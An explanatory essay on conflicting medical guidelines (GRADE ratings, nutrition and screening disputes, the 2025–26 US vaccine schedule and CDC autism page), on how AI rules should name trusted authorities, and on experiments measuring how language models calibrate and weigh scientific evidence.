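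Values mattered as much as the evidence ratings. The NutriRECS panel took the perspective of one person deciding what to eat, and its review of people's preferences found that meat eaters enjoy meat and don't want to give it up. It deliberately left out the environment and animal welfare. Seven fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 people over a lifetime may not persuade someone who enjoys meat to change their diet. For a body advising a population of 100 million, the same figure means 700,000 fewer cancer deaths, if the link is causal. Swapping the ratings alone might not have changed the panel's advice, because it could have been certain of the effect and still thought it too small to recommend a change.

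Within days *The New York Times* reported that Bradley Johnston, who led the project, had earlier reviewed sugar guidelines with money from a group that food companies fund. Johnston hadn't declared it because the journal asked only about the previous three years. The journal later published a correction about a grant that did fall within that period. The grant was for work on dietary fats and came from a Texas university agency that receives some money from the beef industry. But *JAMA* reported in 2020 that a group behind the protests had partners that sold plant-based foods. Guyatt, a founder of GRADE, was a NutriRECS author, and several critics had built careers on the cohort studies that GRADE marks down.

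Both sides of this dispute have conflicts of interest. These might explain why each side chose its rating system, but whether the system is right has to be judged on its merits.

### Instruments for settling a dispute

AGREE II (2010) is the usual checklist for appraising a guideline. Two to four appraisers score 23 items from 1 to 7 in six domains: scope, involvement of the people affected, rigour, clarity, applicability and editorial independence. They convert each domain's total to a percentage of the possible range. For example, rigour has eight items, so four appraisers can give between 32 and 224 points. If they score every item 5, the total is 160, and the guideline gets (160 − 32)/(224 − 32), or 67%, for rigour.

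Appraisers can use AGREE II to check whether a panel searched properly, linked its advice to the evidence and declared its interests, but not whether the advice is right. The US and Canadian task forces both commission systematic reviews, publish their methods and invite comments on drafts, so both should score well, yet they disagree about breast screening for women in their forties. NutriRECS also followed much of the checklist. It published its reviews, put members of the public on the panel and reported the split vote, but its critics still thought its advice was dangerous. Appraisers can use a later supplement, AGREE-REX, to score how carefully a panel considered values, but not whether it chose the right ones.

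A body can also adapt another body's guideline. In a method called "adolopment", a panel takes over existing evidence tables, fills in its own evidence-to-decision form, and then adopts the original recommendation, changes it or writes a new one. This saves work and helps locate the source of a disagreement, because if two panels start from the same tables, any difference in their advice must come from what they did afterwards. For example, a country with few mammography machines could accept every European estimate and still sensibly decide to start screening at 50. However, it would also inherit any mistakes in the tables.

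Independent appraisal brings in people with no position to defend. By 2011 British experts were arguing bitterly over whether breast screening did more good than harm, and the government and a cancer charity asked the epidemiologist Michael Marmot to chair a panel of outsiders. It reported in 2012 that inviting 1,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 prevents about four deaths from breast cancer and leads to about 13 overdiagnosed cancers. Both camps could use those figures, though not everyone accepted them. The panel thought screening should continue, but it couldn't prove that preventing four deaths outweighs 13 needless treatments, and it wanted women to have the figures so they could decide for themselves.

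Joint panels of rival bodies can remove accidental differences, such as different search dates or definitions, and they force members to say where they still disagree. But they bind only the bodies that take part. In March 2008 the American Cancer Society, radiologists and bowel specialists jointly issued bowel cancer screening advice that accepted two new tests, a scan and a DNA test. Seven months later the US task force, which had not joined them, found the evidence for both tests insufficient.

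All these instruments depend on bodies publishing their reasoning, so they are much less useful when an official body changes its advice without explaining why.

### Rival vaccine schedules

Until 2025 nearly every American doctor, insurer and state followed one childhood vaccine schedule. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes how the federal advisory committee used to prepare its advice. For a year or two before a new vaccine reached the market, committee members met monthly with government scientists and medical society representatives to review data on the disease and on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness.

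Through changes that began in May 2025, Kennedy and the CDC cut the routine schedule from 17 diseases to 11 and from 13 vaccines to 7, according to KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026). The most sweeping changes came last, in a revised schedule the CDC announced on 5 January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* notes that this revision differed from earlier updates in its process, timeline and methods. On 26 January the American Academy of Pediatrics published a rival schedule covering 18 diseases, and CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* reports that twelve major medical organisations endorsed it.

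The four questions give a fairly clear result here. AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule* points out that the CDC had no new data supporting the change, so new studies don't explain it. The agency wanted to bring the US closer to other rich countries, some of which vaccinate all children against fewer diseases. That is a legitimate argument in principle, but a country's schedule depends on how common each disease is there and how easily sick children can see a doctor. Pediatricians objected that the CDC had ignored these differences. The agency also didn't publish the usual ratings, so nobody can tell whether it read the old studies differently.

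The states' response followed party lines. By 4 May 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C. relied on a source other than the CDC for recommendations on at least one childhood vaccine, and 27 of these 30 did so for all childhood vaccines. According to the table in KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), the 30 include all 25 places with Democratic leaders but only five of the 26 states with Republican governors. Viruses behave the same way in Oregon and Idaho, so evidence can't explain this pattern, and the pattern doesn't show which side is right.

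By late 2026 the federal position was confused. The March court order still blocked the January cuts, but in August President Trump signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and longer gaps between them, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. The August order also called for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots and gave a new task force a role in federal recommendations. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) predicted little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar moves and many states no longer followed federal advice.

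Future federal evidence may also be harder to interpret. CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* describes the health department's October proposal to pay doctors to report possible vaccine injuries. Payment could bring in real cases that doctors now fail to report, but it would also raise the number of reports even if vaccines had become no more harmful. Someone who compared the totals before and after could easily conclude, wrongly, that vaccines had become more dangerous.

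### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

On 19 November 2025 the CDC changed a web page to assert that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. The statement stayed at the top of the page as a heading, with an asterisk added, so anyone could quote the CDC for either view. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reported that, according to a footnote, the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee.

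The CDC argued that studies have not ruled out a link. That is a poor reason to call the statement unsupported, because a study can only rule out effects above some size. A 2019 Danish study followed about 657,000 children and found that those who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had 0.93 times the rate of autism of those who hadn't (interval 0.85 to 1.02). About 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis, so the top of that interval would mean roughly one extra case per 5,000 children. The CDC could fairly say that researchers had studied some other infant vaccines less. But a body that demands proof of no effect without stating a threshold could call almost any claim of safety unsupported.

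### How chatbots answer

A chatbot's answer to a parent may now depend on whether it can search the web. A model that learned from older text and can't search will probably repeat the CDC's former position. One that searches may find the new page, and may pick up either its heading or its text. Nobody seems to have published a proper before-and-after test of the major chatbots on this question, so we don't know how the change has affected their answers. Two experiments on related problems give some idea of what to expect.

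Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, gave nine models pairs of contradictory clinical rules, such as two minimum ages for the same drug. One rule came from a real US drug label, and the other was a copy with the number changed. The models picked the real rule only 51% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance. All nine leaned towards the stricter rule, choosing it in 52% to 87% of cases. When the real rule was the more permissive one, the models with this leaning chose it only 17% to 43% of the time.

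Leaning towards caution is sensible for drug doses but gives no clear guidance on vaccines, where a model could regard either fewer shots or fewer infections as the cautious choice. The models also had to choose between rules with no issuer named, so the experiment doesn't show how the CDC's name would affect their choices.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that, across 14 models and more than 32,000 replies, models kept to their original claim 65% of the time when a user disputed it. On health advice, they passed the decision to someone else in 57% of replies, often by telling the user to see a doctor. That is reasonable when the answer depends on the patient's own history. It helps less when official bodies conflict, because the doctor faces the same two conflicting schedules. A parent who has just read that the CDC doubts a vaccine may also want to know why before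 making an appointment.

### Naming an authority or naming its qualities

A rule that names an authority, such as "on vaccines, follow the CDC", can fail without any change to its wording if the authority changes its guidance. This rule is easy to apply and test, a user can't talk the model out of it, and for decades it would have given good answers. But from 19 November 2025, a model that followed it would have had to tell parents that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim.

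Legislators had already faced this problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that many federal and state laws refer to the recommendations of the CDC or its committee, so a change in the advice can alter what insurers must cover or how people can get a vaccine. Most of the states that broke away turned to another named body, usually the pediatricians, which leaves them exposed to the same failure if that body deteriorates. In 2025, California instead adopted the committee's recommendations as of 1 January that year as a baseline and let its health department update them. Fixing the date protects the baseline from a later takeover of the committee, but the advice becomes outdated unless someone competent keeps revising it.

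The alternative is to name the qualities an authority must have. A rule could tell a model to trust a body's advice to the extent that the body publishes a review of the evidence, explains what new evidence led to each change, declares its members' interests, and answers outside comments. The January schedule fails at least the test about new evidence. The pediatricians' academy does better but not perfectly, since its donors include vaccine makers. The US and Canadian task forces pass nearly all of these tests on breast screening, so a model should present both views and explain that they differ mostly over values.

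Such a rule has weaknesses too. A model that already favours one side may judge that side's qualities generously. People can also fake the qualities, for example by publishing a dishonest review. And a body can have most of them and still be wrong, as the WHO was about airborne spread in 2020. The qualities are evidence that a body's advice deserves weight, but they can't replace examining the studies when those are available.

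A workable rule could combine the two by naming default authorities and stating when the model should stop deferring to them. If a named body reversed long-standing advice without publishing a review, the model would not treat the new advice as settled. It would tell the user about the conflict and examine the evidence directly. The condition mentions no party or person, and it would apply equally if the pediatricians did the same.

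Suppose a parent asked such a model in December 2026 whether a newborn needs the hepatitis B vaccine. It could answer that the pediatricians recommend a dose at birth, that the federal committee voted to weaken that advice in 2025, and that a court has since set the vote aside, as Raymond reports. It could then explain that infection at birth usually becomes lifelong and can lead to liver cancer, that testing the mother can miss an infection, and that the vaccine has a long safety record. The parent would then know who disagrees and have the facts needed to judge the disagreement.

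## Revising the rules

An AI rule that named GRADE as its standard would have the same weakness as one that named the CDC, because GRADE has changed while keeping its name. Since 2004 its developers have redefined what a rating means and disagreed about what rating observational studies should start with. By 2025 the guidance was so scattered that leading GRADE researchers had produced two new guides to it.

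### What a rating means

GRADE's developers at first defined the "quality" of evidence by how likely further research was to change confidence in the estimated effect. High quality meant that a change was very unlikely, and low quality meant that it was very likely. This definition is awkward when no more research is coming. For example, nobody will run a trial of putting babies to sleep on their fronts, so predicting how one would change the estimate is of little use to parents.

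A later definition dropped the forecast and made the rating a measure of how confident reviewers were that the estimate was correct or, for a guideline panel, good enough to support a decision. The term also changed from "quality" to "confidence in estimates" and then to "certainty", though Schünemann and colleagues use the terms interchangeably in their 2013 handbook. "Quality" was probably the worst of the three because it sounds like a judgment of the researchers, who can run a flawless trial and still leave a lot of doubt if it includes only 40 people.

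But nobody should be confident that an estimate is exactly correct. If trials suggest that a drug prevents 1.3 strokes per 100 patients, the true figure is almost certainly something else. Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017), in *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, pointed out that decisions seldom depend on the exact figure. A patient who would take a blood thinner to cut their risk of stroke by 2 percentage points would take it whether the true reduction was 2.1 points or 3. The paper therefore redefined certainty as how sure one is that the true effect lies in a stated range or on one side of a threshold.

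In their main example, the confidence interval around those 1.3 strokes runs from 0.6 to 2.0. If the drug is cheap and harmless, a panel might recommend it for preventing as few as 0.5 strokes per 100 patients. The whole interval is above that threshold, so certainty is high. If the drug also causes 0.5 heart attacks per 100 patients, the panel might want it to prevent at least one stroke. The interval now crosses the threshold, and certainty falls to moderate, although the evidence about strokes hasn't changed.

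The threshold can also depend on money. Ticagrelor, a drug given after heart attacks, may prevent one death per 100 patients in a year. A rich country might pay for that and be highly certain that the benefit is large enough. A poor country that would have to give up other care to buy the drug might require it to prevent ten deaths per 100 patients, and could be highly certain that the benefit is too small.

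The 2017 definition makes more sense than the earlier ones, but it weakens the separation between certainty and advice that GRADE was designed to provide. In the stroke example, a side effect on the heart lowered the certainty rating for strokes. A doctor who reads "moderate certainty" can't tell whether the trials were weak or the side effects were serious unless the panel states its threshold. Hultcrantz and colleagues ask panels to state it, but they concede that very few people may be able to set thresholds for several benefits and harms at once.

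To help, they sorted ratings by how much context went into the threshold. A "non-contextualised" rating might concern only whether there is any effect. A "partly contextualised" one concerns whether the effect is trivial, small, moderate or large, and a "fully contextualised" one reflects all the critical outcomes and how patients value them. *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews*, a primer for global health researchers, repeats these categories.

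In August 2025 the working group abandoned these categories. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) explains that later papers had used them inconsistently and that some users found them confusing. Panels should now just state the threshold or range they chose. The group had developed the 2017 scheme through brainstorming, workshops and discussion at meetings. Asking a few dozen ordinary reviewers to classify their own thresholds might have exposed the confusion much sooner.

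### Where observational studies start

GRADE originally started observational studies at low certainty, because some confounding may survive any statistical adjustment. In 2019 new guidance let these studies start at high certainty if raters used ROBINS-I, a tool for judging bias in non-randomised studies. Raters who use the tool already count the lack of randomisation as a source of bias, so starting at low as well would penalise the studies twice for it. In the tool's revised version, raters list the confounders that matter for the question, then answer three to 11 questions in each of seven domains and rate each domain's risk of bias as low, moderate, serious or critical.

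In *Intake of dietary fats and fatty acids*, a review of diet and diabetes, for example, the reviewers gave cohort studies a high initial rating, then lowered it two levels for the lack of randomisation unless their design reduced confounding and selection bias.

Guyatt and colleagues kept the low start in Core GRADE. They write that the two routes should lead to the same final rating. The studies of babies' sleeping positions, which gain one level for their large effect, are a convenient test if we assume they have no other faults that would change the rating.

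| Route | Start | Confounding | Large effect | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core GRADE | Low | Already counted | Up one | Moderate |
| ROBINS-I, no credit for design | High | Down two | Up one | Moderate |
| ROBINS-I, some credit for design | High | Down one | Up one | High |
| Low start, then a deduction for the same confounding (an error) | Low | Down one | Not allowed | Very low |

So the routes agree if raters who start at high always take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, but they diverge if raters give credit for a good design. The gap matters most when effects are modest. If researchers carefully copied a trial's design and found 18% fewer heart attacks, Core GRADE would leave the evidence at low because the effect is too small to raise it, while raters using ROBINS-I could reach moderate or even high.

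The early studies of hormone replacement and heart disease show the danger of starting the rating at high. Core GRADE would have rated those studies low at best. Raters who started at high and found the researchers' adjustments convincing might have lowered the rating by one level or not at all, and concluded that hormones "likely" protect the heart. They could have listed confounders such as smoking and exercise, but they would have missed any that nobody had thought of.

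Starting observational studies at a low rating therefore seems the safer default. It does underrate the best of them, and those that closely copied a trial have mostly agreed with that trial's results. A written exception for such studies would be simpler than putting every cohort study through ROBINS-I, which Guyatt and colleagues say reviewers often misunderstand and take a long time to complete.

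In a third version, from Australia's medical research council (NHMRC), randomised and non-randomised trials both get a starting rating of high, while observational studies start at low. In Salcher-Konrad and colleagues' comparison of drug studies, the non-randomised experiments were the ones that exaggerated benefits on average, so this compromise may give the higher rating to the wrong group.

Reviewers have also mixed the routes. *Use of gonadotropin-releasing hormone agonists in transgender and gender diverse youth*, a review of puberty blockers, used ROBINS-I but described observational studies as starting at low. *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a review of Chinese health insurance, used the same tool and started at high. Lowering the rating by one level, as the insurance review does for a serious concern about bias, would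 leave the evidence at moderate in that review but at very low in the review of puberty blockers. Campaigners quote ratings of the evidence on puberty blockers when arguing over whether to ban them, and few of their listeners will know that the starting level depends on which guidance the reviewers followed.

### The GRADE Book and Core GRADE

The official handbook dates from 2003, and its editors last updated it fully in 2013. They promised to keep it current as journal articles became outdated. Instead, new guidance came out in articles across several journals, and these articles overlapped with or modified one another. In 2020, the handbook still lacked both the 2017 definition and the 2019 rule on starting levels.

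One answer was a new official text, the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Book*, which has been online since 2024. Cochrane (2025) reported the launch of a new version with "major changes" based on decision thresholds. The working group presents the book as the most accurate and up-to-date account of GRADE, for everyone from clinicians to specialists in evidence synthesis. It was due to replace the old handbook completely by the end of 2026. Until then, readers had to use the handbook wherever there was no new chapter, so they could be working from two definitions of certainty at once.

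The other answer was Core GRADE, which Guyatt and other leading GRADE methodologists published in 2025 without the working group's formal endorsement. Guyatt and colleagues argue that users need a concise account of the essentials more than a complete one, and they added flow charts. Simplicity has much in its favour, since experienced reviewers disagree even about the basic ratings. But a reviewer who follows Guyatt, GRADE's best-known founder, can now depart from the official text.

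The two camps overlap. Guyatt co-wrote the 2025 paper that dropped the context categories, and Hultcrantz, who led that paper, helped to write Core GRADE. Guyatt and Schünemann both co-wrote new official guidance on using trials and observational studies together, *Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development, and Evaluation guidance 44* (Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues, February 2026). Under this guidance, reviewers first choose their thresholds and rate each body of evidence. They then compare the estimated effects, check whether one body is strong where the other is weak, and decide whether to use one or both.

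Suppose good trials show that a drug prevents fractures in 60-year-olds, but reviewers want to know whether it works in 85-year-olds. Cohort studies have followed people of that age, but their results might be confounded. If the trials and cohort studies find the same reduction in fractures, the cohort studies ease the worry about age and the trials ease the worry about confounding. Under Core GRADE's simpler rule, reviewers turn to observational studies when there are no trials or when the trials give only low or very low certainty. If these trials gave moderate certainty, a reviewer following Core GRADE might never look at the cohort studies.

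Journals may decide which version people use. In an editorial on clinical guidelines, the *United European Gastroenterology Journal* announced that "nominal use" of GRADE is no longer enough for publication and that authors must follow its steps without ad hoc changes. The editorial uses Core GRADE, the unofficial version, to describe GRADE's principles.

### What users do with old guidance

Old definitions stay in use for years after the working group replaces them. Four years after the switch to thresholds, Cochrane's training slides, *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), still defined low certainty as meaning that the true effect "may be substantially different" from the estimate. The slides also started non-randomised studies at low certainty and mentioned the ROBINS-I exception only in a footnote. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*,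 a review of treatments for jaw pain, used a similar definition. It also judged inconsistency partly by I², a statistic that Core GRADE warns reviewers not to rely on.

*Evidence-based core information for health communication of tobacco control* used an even older definition, the one about future research. It also scored the four levels 2, 1, −1 and −2, which makes the gap between moderate and low twice as large as the other gaps.

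Other errors come from applying current rules too mechanically. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency* describes a review of malaria drugs that had too few patients to detect a 25% reduction in risk reliably but enough to detect a 30% reduction. The choice between these thresholds is a matter of judgement, but at a baseline risk of 10%, choosing 30% cuts the number of patients needed from about 4,000 to about 2,700. The paper places the concern at the lower end of "serious", which lowers the rating by one level, and recommends that reviewers report how close the call was. The survey *GRADE Use in Evidence Syntheses Published in High-Impact-Factor Gynecology and Obstetrics Journals* warns that reviewers may count confounding twice, as in the last row of the table above.

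These examples don't show how common each mistake is. The working group's leaders take the difficulties seriously enough to answer a paper about them by Andric and colleagues. *Challenges in using GRADE by systematic review authors* (Langendam, Neumann and Schünemann, 2026) offers ways to overcome them. Better instructions would help prevent some of these errors, but they wouldn't reach reviewers who copy their methods section from an older review.

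### Amending an AI specification

Official amendments to GRADE take a long time. A project group drafts the guidance and presents it at meetings of the working group, and a smaller guidance group approves the result. Cuello-Garcia and colleagues presented their drafts in September 2023 and May 2024, and their paper appeared in a February 2026 journal issue.

OpenAI can move much faster with its Model Spec, since any employee may propose a change and the staff who approve it all work for one company. OpenAI says it usually updates the spec in response to public feedback, problems found internally, changes in its wider policies, and new products or abilities. It usually aims to write rules up to three months ahead of what its models do. Anthropic also expects to revise its constitution, and asks its models for comments on it.

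OpenAI argues that published rules constrain a developer because any change to them has to be explicit. Readers can compare editions to see what changed, but it is harder to find out why, because OpenAI's account of the process mentions no public record of who approved a change or which proposals failed. By contrast, the 2025 paper that dropped GRADE's context categories listed 14 authors and gave the reason in its abstract.

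Unlike GRADE, OpenAI has a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible and shows where models' behaviour differs from the text. When training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the model's behaviour or the text. Changing the text is sometimes right, as it was when GRADE dropped categories that people couldn't use. But if a model expressed less doubt than a rule required, OpenAI could also remove the mismatch by weakening the rule. An outsider would need to see the reasons for a change, and preferably the test results from before and after, to know whether OpenAI had corrected a bad rule or weakened a good one to fit the model.

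How soon a changed rule affects a model's behaviour depends on how the developer applies it. xAI could delete a line from Grok's system prompt and change its answers the same day, leaving little time for anyone to object. A rule applied through training takes effect only in a new model, and people may keep using the old one. OpenAI notes that its compliance scores make older models look slightly worse because they are tested partly against policies written after their release. Checking whether a model broke a rule therefore requires knowing which edition of the rules its developer was using when it trained that model. Developers could publish this with each release.

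## How language models weigh evidence in experiments

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each new result changes a language model's belief and how much it should. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, uses real data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are linked to which human traits. It has 96,000 cases, called episodes, for training models and 6,000 for testing them.

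Each episode gives a model a hypothesis and up to 16 related results. The model then estimates the probability that an experiment it hasn't been shown supports the hypothesis. In one episode, the hypothesis was that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, makes a certain gene more active in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included one result in which the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and another in which the drug raised it by about as much in skin cancer cells. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis.

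### Good ranking, poor probabilities

Igoe and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a supported hypothesis as 1 and an unsupported one as 0. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses were supported, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get their best average score only by stating the probability they believe. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being supported, saying 70% scores 0.21 on average, while saying 50% or 90% scores 0.25.

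Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288, both worse than always answering 50%. Yet they ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, each model would give the supported one the higher probability about three times out of four. They scored poorly because their probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 25 percentage points on average, mostly by being too low.

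Part of this error may come from the design of the test. Only about 9% of the drug results and 10% of the gene dependency results in the source data are positive, but Igoe and colleagues raised the share to half. Given how rare such effects are, it would be reasonable for a model to start from a low probability. The differences between fields fit this explanation. The genetic data come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, and Claude Opus 5's average error on them was only 8 points, compared with more than 30 in each of the other fields.

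### Updates that are too large

To study single updates, Igoe and colleagues revealed the results one at a time and asked the model for a new probability after each. They measured every change in decibans, a unit that doesn't depend on the model's starting probability. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The weight of a piece of evidence in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds.

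Suppose a model raises its probability for a claim from 20% to 60% after seeing a result. Its odds go from 0.25 to 1.5, a sixfold increase, so it gave the result about 7.8 decibans of weight. Ten decibans would multiply the odds by ten. The final probability also depends heavily on the starting point. A model that correctly gives the evidence ten decibans ends up at about 50% if it starts at 9%, and at about 91% if it starts at 50%.

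If a model's updates are the right size, hypotheses whose odds it has just raised sixfold (7.8 decibans) should have about six times the odds of being supported as hypotheses that started at the same probability and barely moved. No model met this standard. Qwen3, an open model, did worst when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates were then about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. When it raised a hypothesis from 20% to 60%, the evidence on average justified raising it only to about 24%. The two frontier models also overreacted, but less.

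The measurement somewhat exaggerates how much models overreact to evidence. A model that answers in words gives slightly different probabilities each time, and this random variation looks like overreaction. But Igoe and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3 that outputs a number directly, without this variation, and its updates were still more than twice as large as they should have been.

A model can overreact to single results and still learn little from all of them together, because large shifts in its confidence in opposite directions cancel out. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved only 1.4 decibans towards the truth on average, which is like going from 50% to 58% confidence.

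The untrained Qwen3 also combined evidence inconsistently. Seeing a supporting result and an opposing one together should shift a model's estimate by the sum of their separate effects. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its shift differed from that sum by about 7.5 decibans, a factor of almost six in the odds.

### Drugs that work the same way

Biologists ranked the kinds of evidence in each field by relevance. For the drug experiments, they ranked evidence from the same drug in a different cell line highest, followed by a different drug with the same mechanism, then an unrelated drug in the same cells, and finally a summary of the drug's effects across all genes. A model that followed this ranking would update most on evidence near the top.

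All the models gave evidence from drugs with a shared mechanism less weight than the ranking implied. For example, encorafenib blocks a protein called BRAF, so an experiment with another BRAF blocker should be informative about it, but the models gave this evidence less weight than the biologists did. Most of the models, especially Claude Opus 5, also gave too much weight to the broad summaries.

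It isn't clear that the models were wrong about mechanisms. The ranking is expert opinion, and Igoe and colleagues accept that it may be wrong. The models they trained on actual outcomes stopped overrating the summaries but still gave little weight to shared mechanisms. If such evidence predicted outcomes as well as the biologists thought, training should have led the models to give it more weight.

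### An instruction compared with training

Igoe and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was a written rule in the prompt to start from a prior probability of 50%. This improved calibration modestly but made the models worse at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones, even though 50% was the correct starting point. Low starting points therefore can't fully explain the poor scores, unless the models didn't apply the rule properly.

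Another remedy was to correct the model's probabilities afterwards with a formula that shifts and stretches them to match the real frequencies. This removes most of the calibration error and leaves the ranking of the probabilities almost unchanged, but fitting the formula requires enough cases whose outcomes are already known.

Training was the most effective remedy. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a reward based on the Brier score of each probability it stated, and called the resulting model Ibis0. They also trained the classifier, the version that outputs a number directly, using a different proper scoring rule.

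| Forecaster | Brier score | Average calibration error | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 points | 50% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning, untrained | 0.334 | 31 points | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 26 points | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 24 points | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5, corrected afterwards | 0.200 | 3 points | 75% |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | 0.193 | 3 points | 77% |
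| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 7 points | 82% |

Training improved calibration and ranking. It also brought Ibis0's updates close to the right size when the model did not use reasoning. The classifier had the best overall score, but its updates were still too large, and it gave extra weight to whatever evidence came first. A good average score therefore does not guarantee that a model handles each piece of evidence well.

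When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking. The test's design may explain part of the calibration result. In each field, half of the hypotheses were supported, so a model that had only learned to centre its answers on 50% would look well calibrated in a field it had never seen.

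Igoe and colleagues also used the classifier to calculate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by a prompted frontier model. But they measured that information with the same classifier, which favours a method designed to reduce the classifier's uncertainty. When they asked Ibis0 directly which experiment to run, it did no better than the other models.

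Edison Scientific employs all the researchers and made both the benchmark and the winning model. It has released the data, code and models, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. EDB-Bio also presents results as tidy summaries, without the dropouts, sponsors and unpublished trials that make medical evidence hard to judge.

### Changing the name on an argument

A model may also respond to the stated source of an argument. Loi's preregistered study of source attribution used two opposing arguments on each of three topics: AI policy in the United States, Germany's constitutional limit on public debt, and nuclear energy in Switzerland. Each argument appeared under the names of different organisations.

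Pairing each argument with each name separates several possible causes. A general bias toward one organisation would raise its ratings by the same amount for both arguments. A weaker argument would get lower ratings under both names. Neither effect can explain a statistical interaction, in which the gap between the organisations' ratings changes with the argument.

The clearest example came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated arguments about AI from 0 to 1. The names were CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and College Republicans, a conservative student organisation.

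| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The name made almost no difference to the civil-rights argument, but the same national-security argument, word for word, scored 0.28 lower under CODEPINK's name. The interaction was −0.301. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol also had interactions larger than 0.05 in magnitude on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev, the automated evaluator, stayed below that on every pair tested.

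A plausible explanation is that GPT-6 Sol treated an argument about national security as unlikely to come from an anti-war group. That might be a reason to doubt that CODEPINK wrote the argument, but not to rate its reasoning as weaker. Loi thinks that in some models, the judgement about who wrote an argument affects the judgement of its reasoning.

The study can't confirm this, because it didn't vary expected position separately from familiarity, expertise or credibility. It also didn't test the arguments without a name attached, so we can't tell whether CODEPINK lost points or College Republicans gained them. For the same reason, the study couldn't test Loi's proposal to give extra credit to speakers who argue against their own interests. In Loi's earlier audit, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for loosening the German debt limit when the speaker was a former finance minister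 known for fiscal strictness. In another conversation, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit when the speaker was a leader of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with the party's usual stance.

An earlier experiment, Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), did include unattributed statements. It collected 192,000 assessments from four models. In one case that Loi quotes, attributing a statement supporting Taiwan's independence to "a person from China" lowered agreement to 0%, from 85% when no source was given. The model's written explanation was that it would expect a Chinese person to agree with the Chinese government.

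### Studies of unequal quality

The arguments in Loi's study have no agreed score, so a rating can be inconsistent but not simply wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on questions with reference answers, drawn from 284 findings in 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave the models the studies the reviewers had used and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether the data were insufficient.

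DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62% of the questions. Accuracy was highest when the reviewers had rated the evidence as high certainty under GRADE, and it fell with each lower rating. It also fell when more of the individual studies conflicted with the review's conclusion. Polzak and colleagues concluded that all the models lacked scepticism towards weak findings. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably better, and extra training on medical texts made performance worse.

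A mismatch with Cochrane isn't always a mistake, especially when certainty is low. Experienced reviewers often disagree about GRADE ratings, so another team might have called some of the "uncertain" effects real. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies. For the rest they saw only an abstract, which seldom mentions a high dropout rate. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

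The models already had the studies that the reviewers had selected, so having a search tool rank papers by level of evidence before the models read them wouldn't have helped much here. Such ranking could stop weak papers from crowding out strong ones, but the models would still have needed to notice when the best available trials were too small or too badly run to support a conclusion.

### Medicine's checklists in the hands of models

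Raters using GRADE judge risk of bias, among other things. For randomised trials, reviewers usually do this with RoB 2, a Cochrane checklist. They answer its questions, and a decision tree converts the answers into a rating for each of five domains and then an overall rating. Giving a model this checklist therefore directly tests how well it applies a detailed written rule about evidence.

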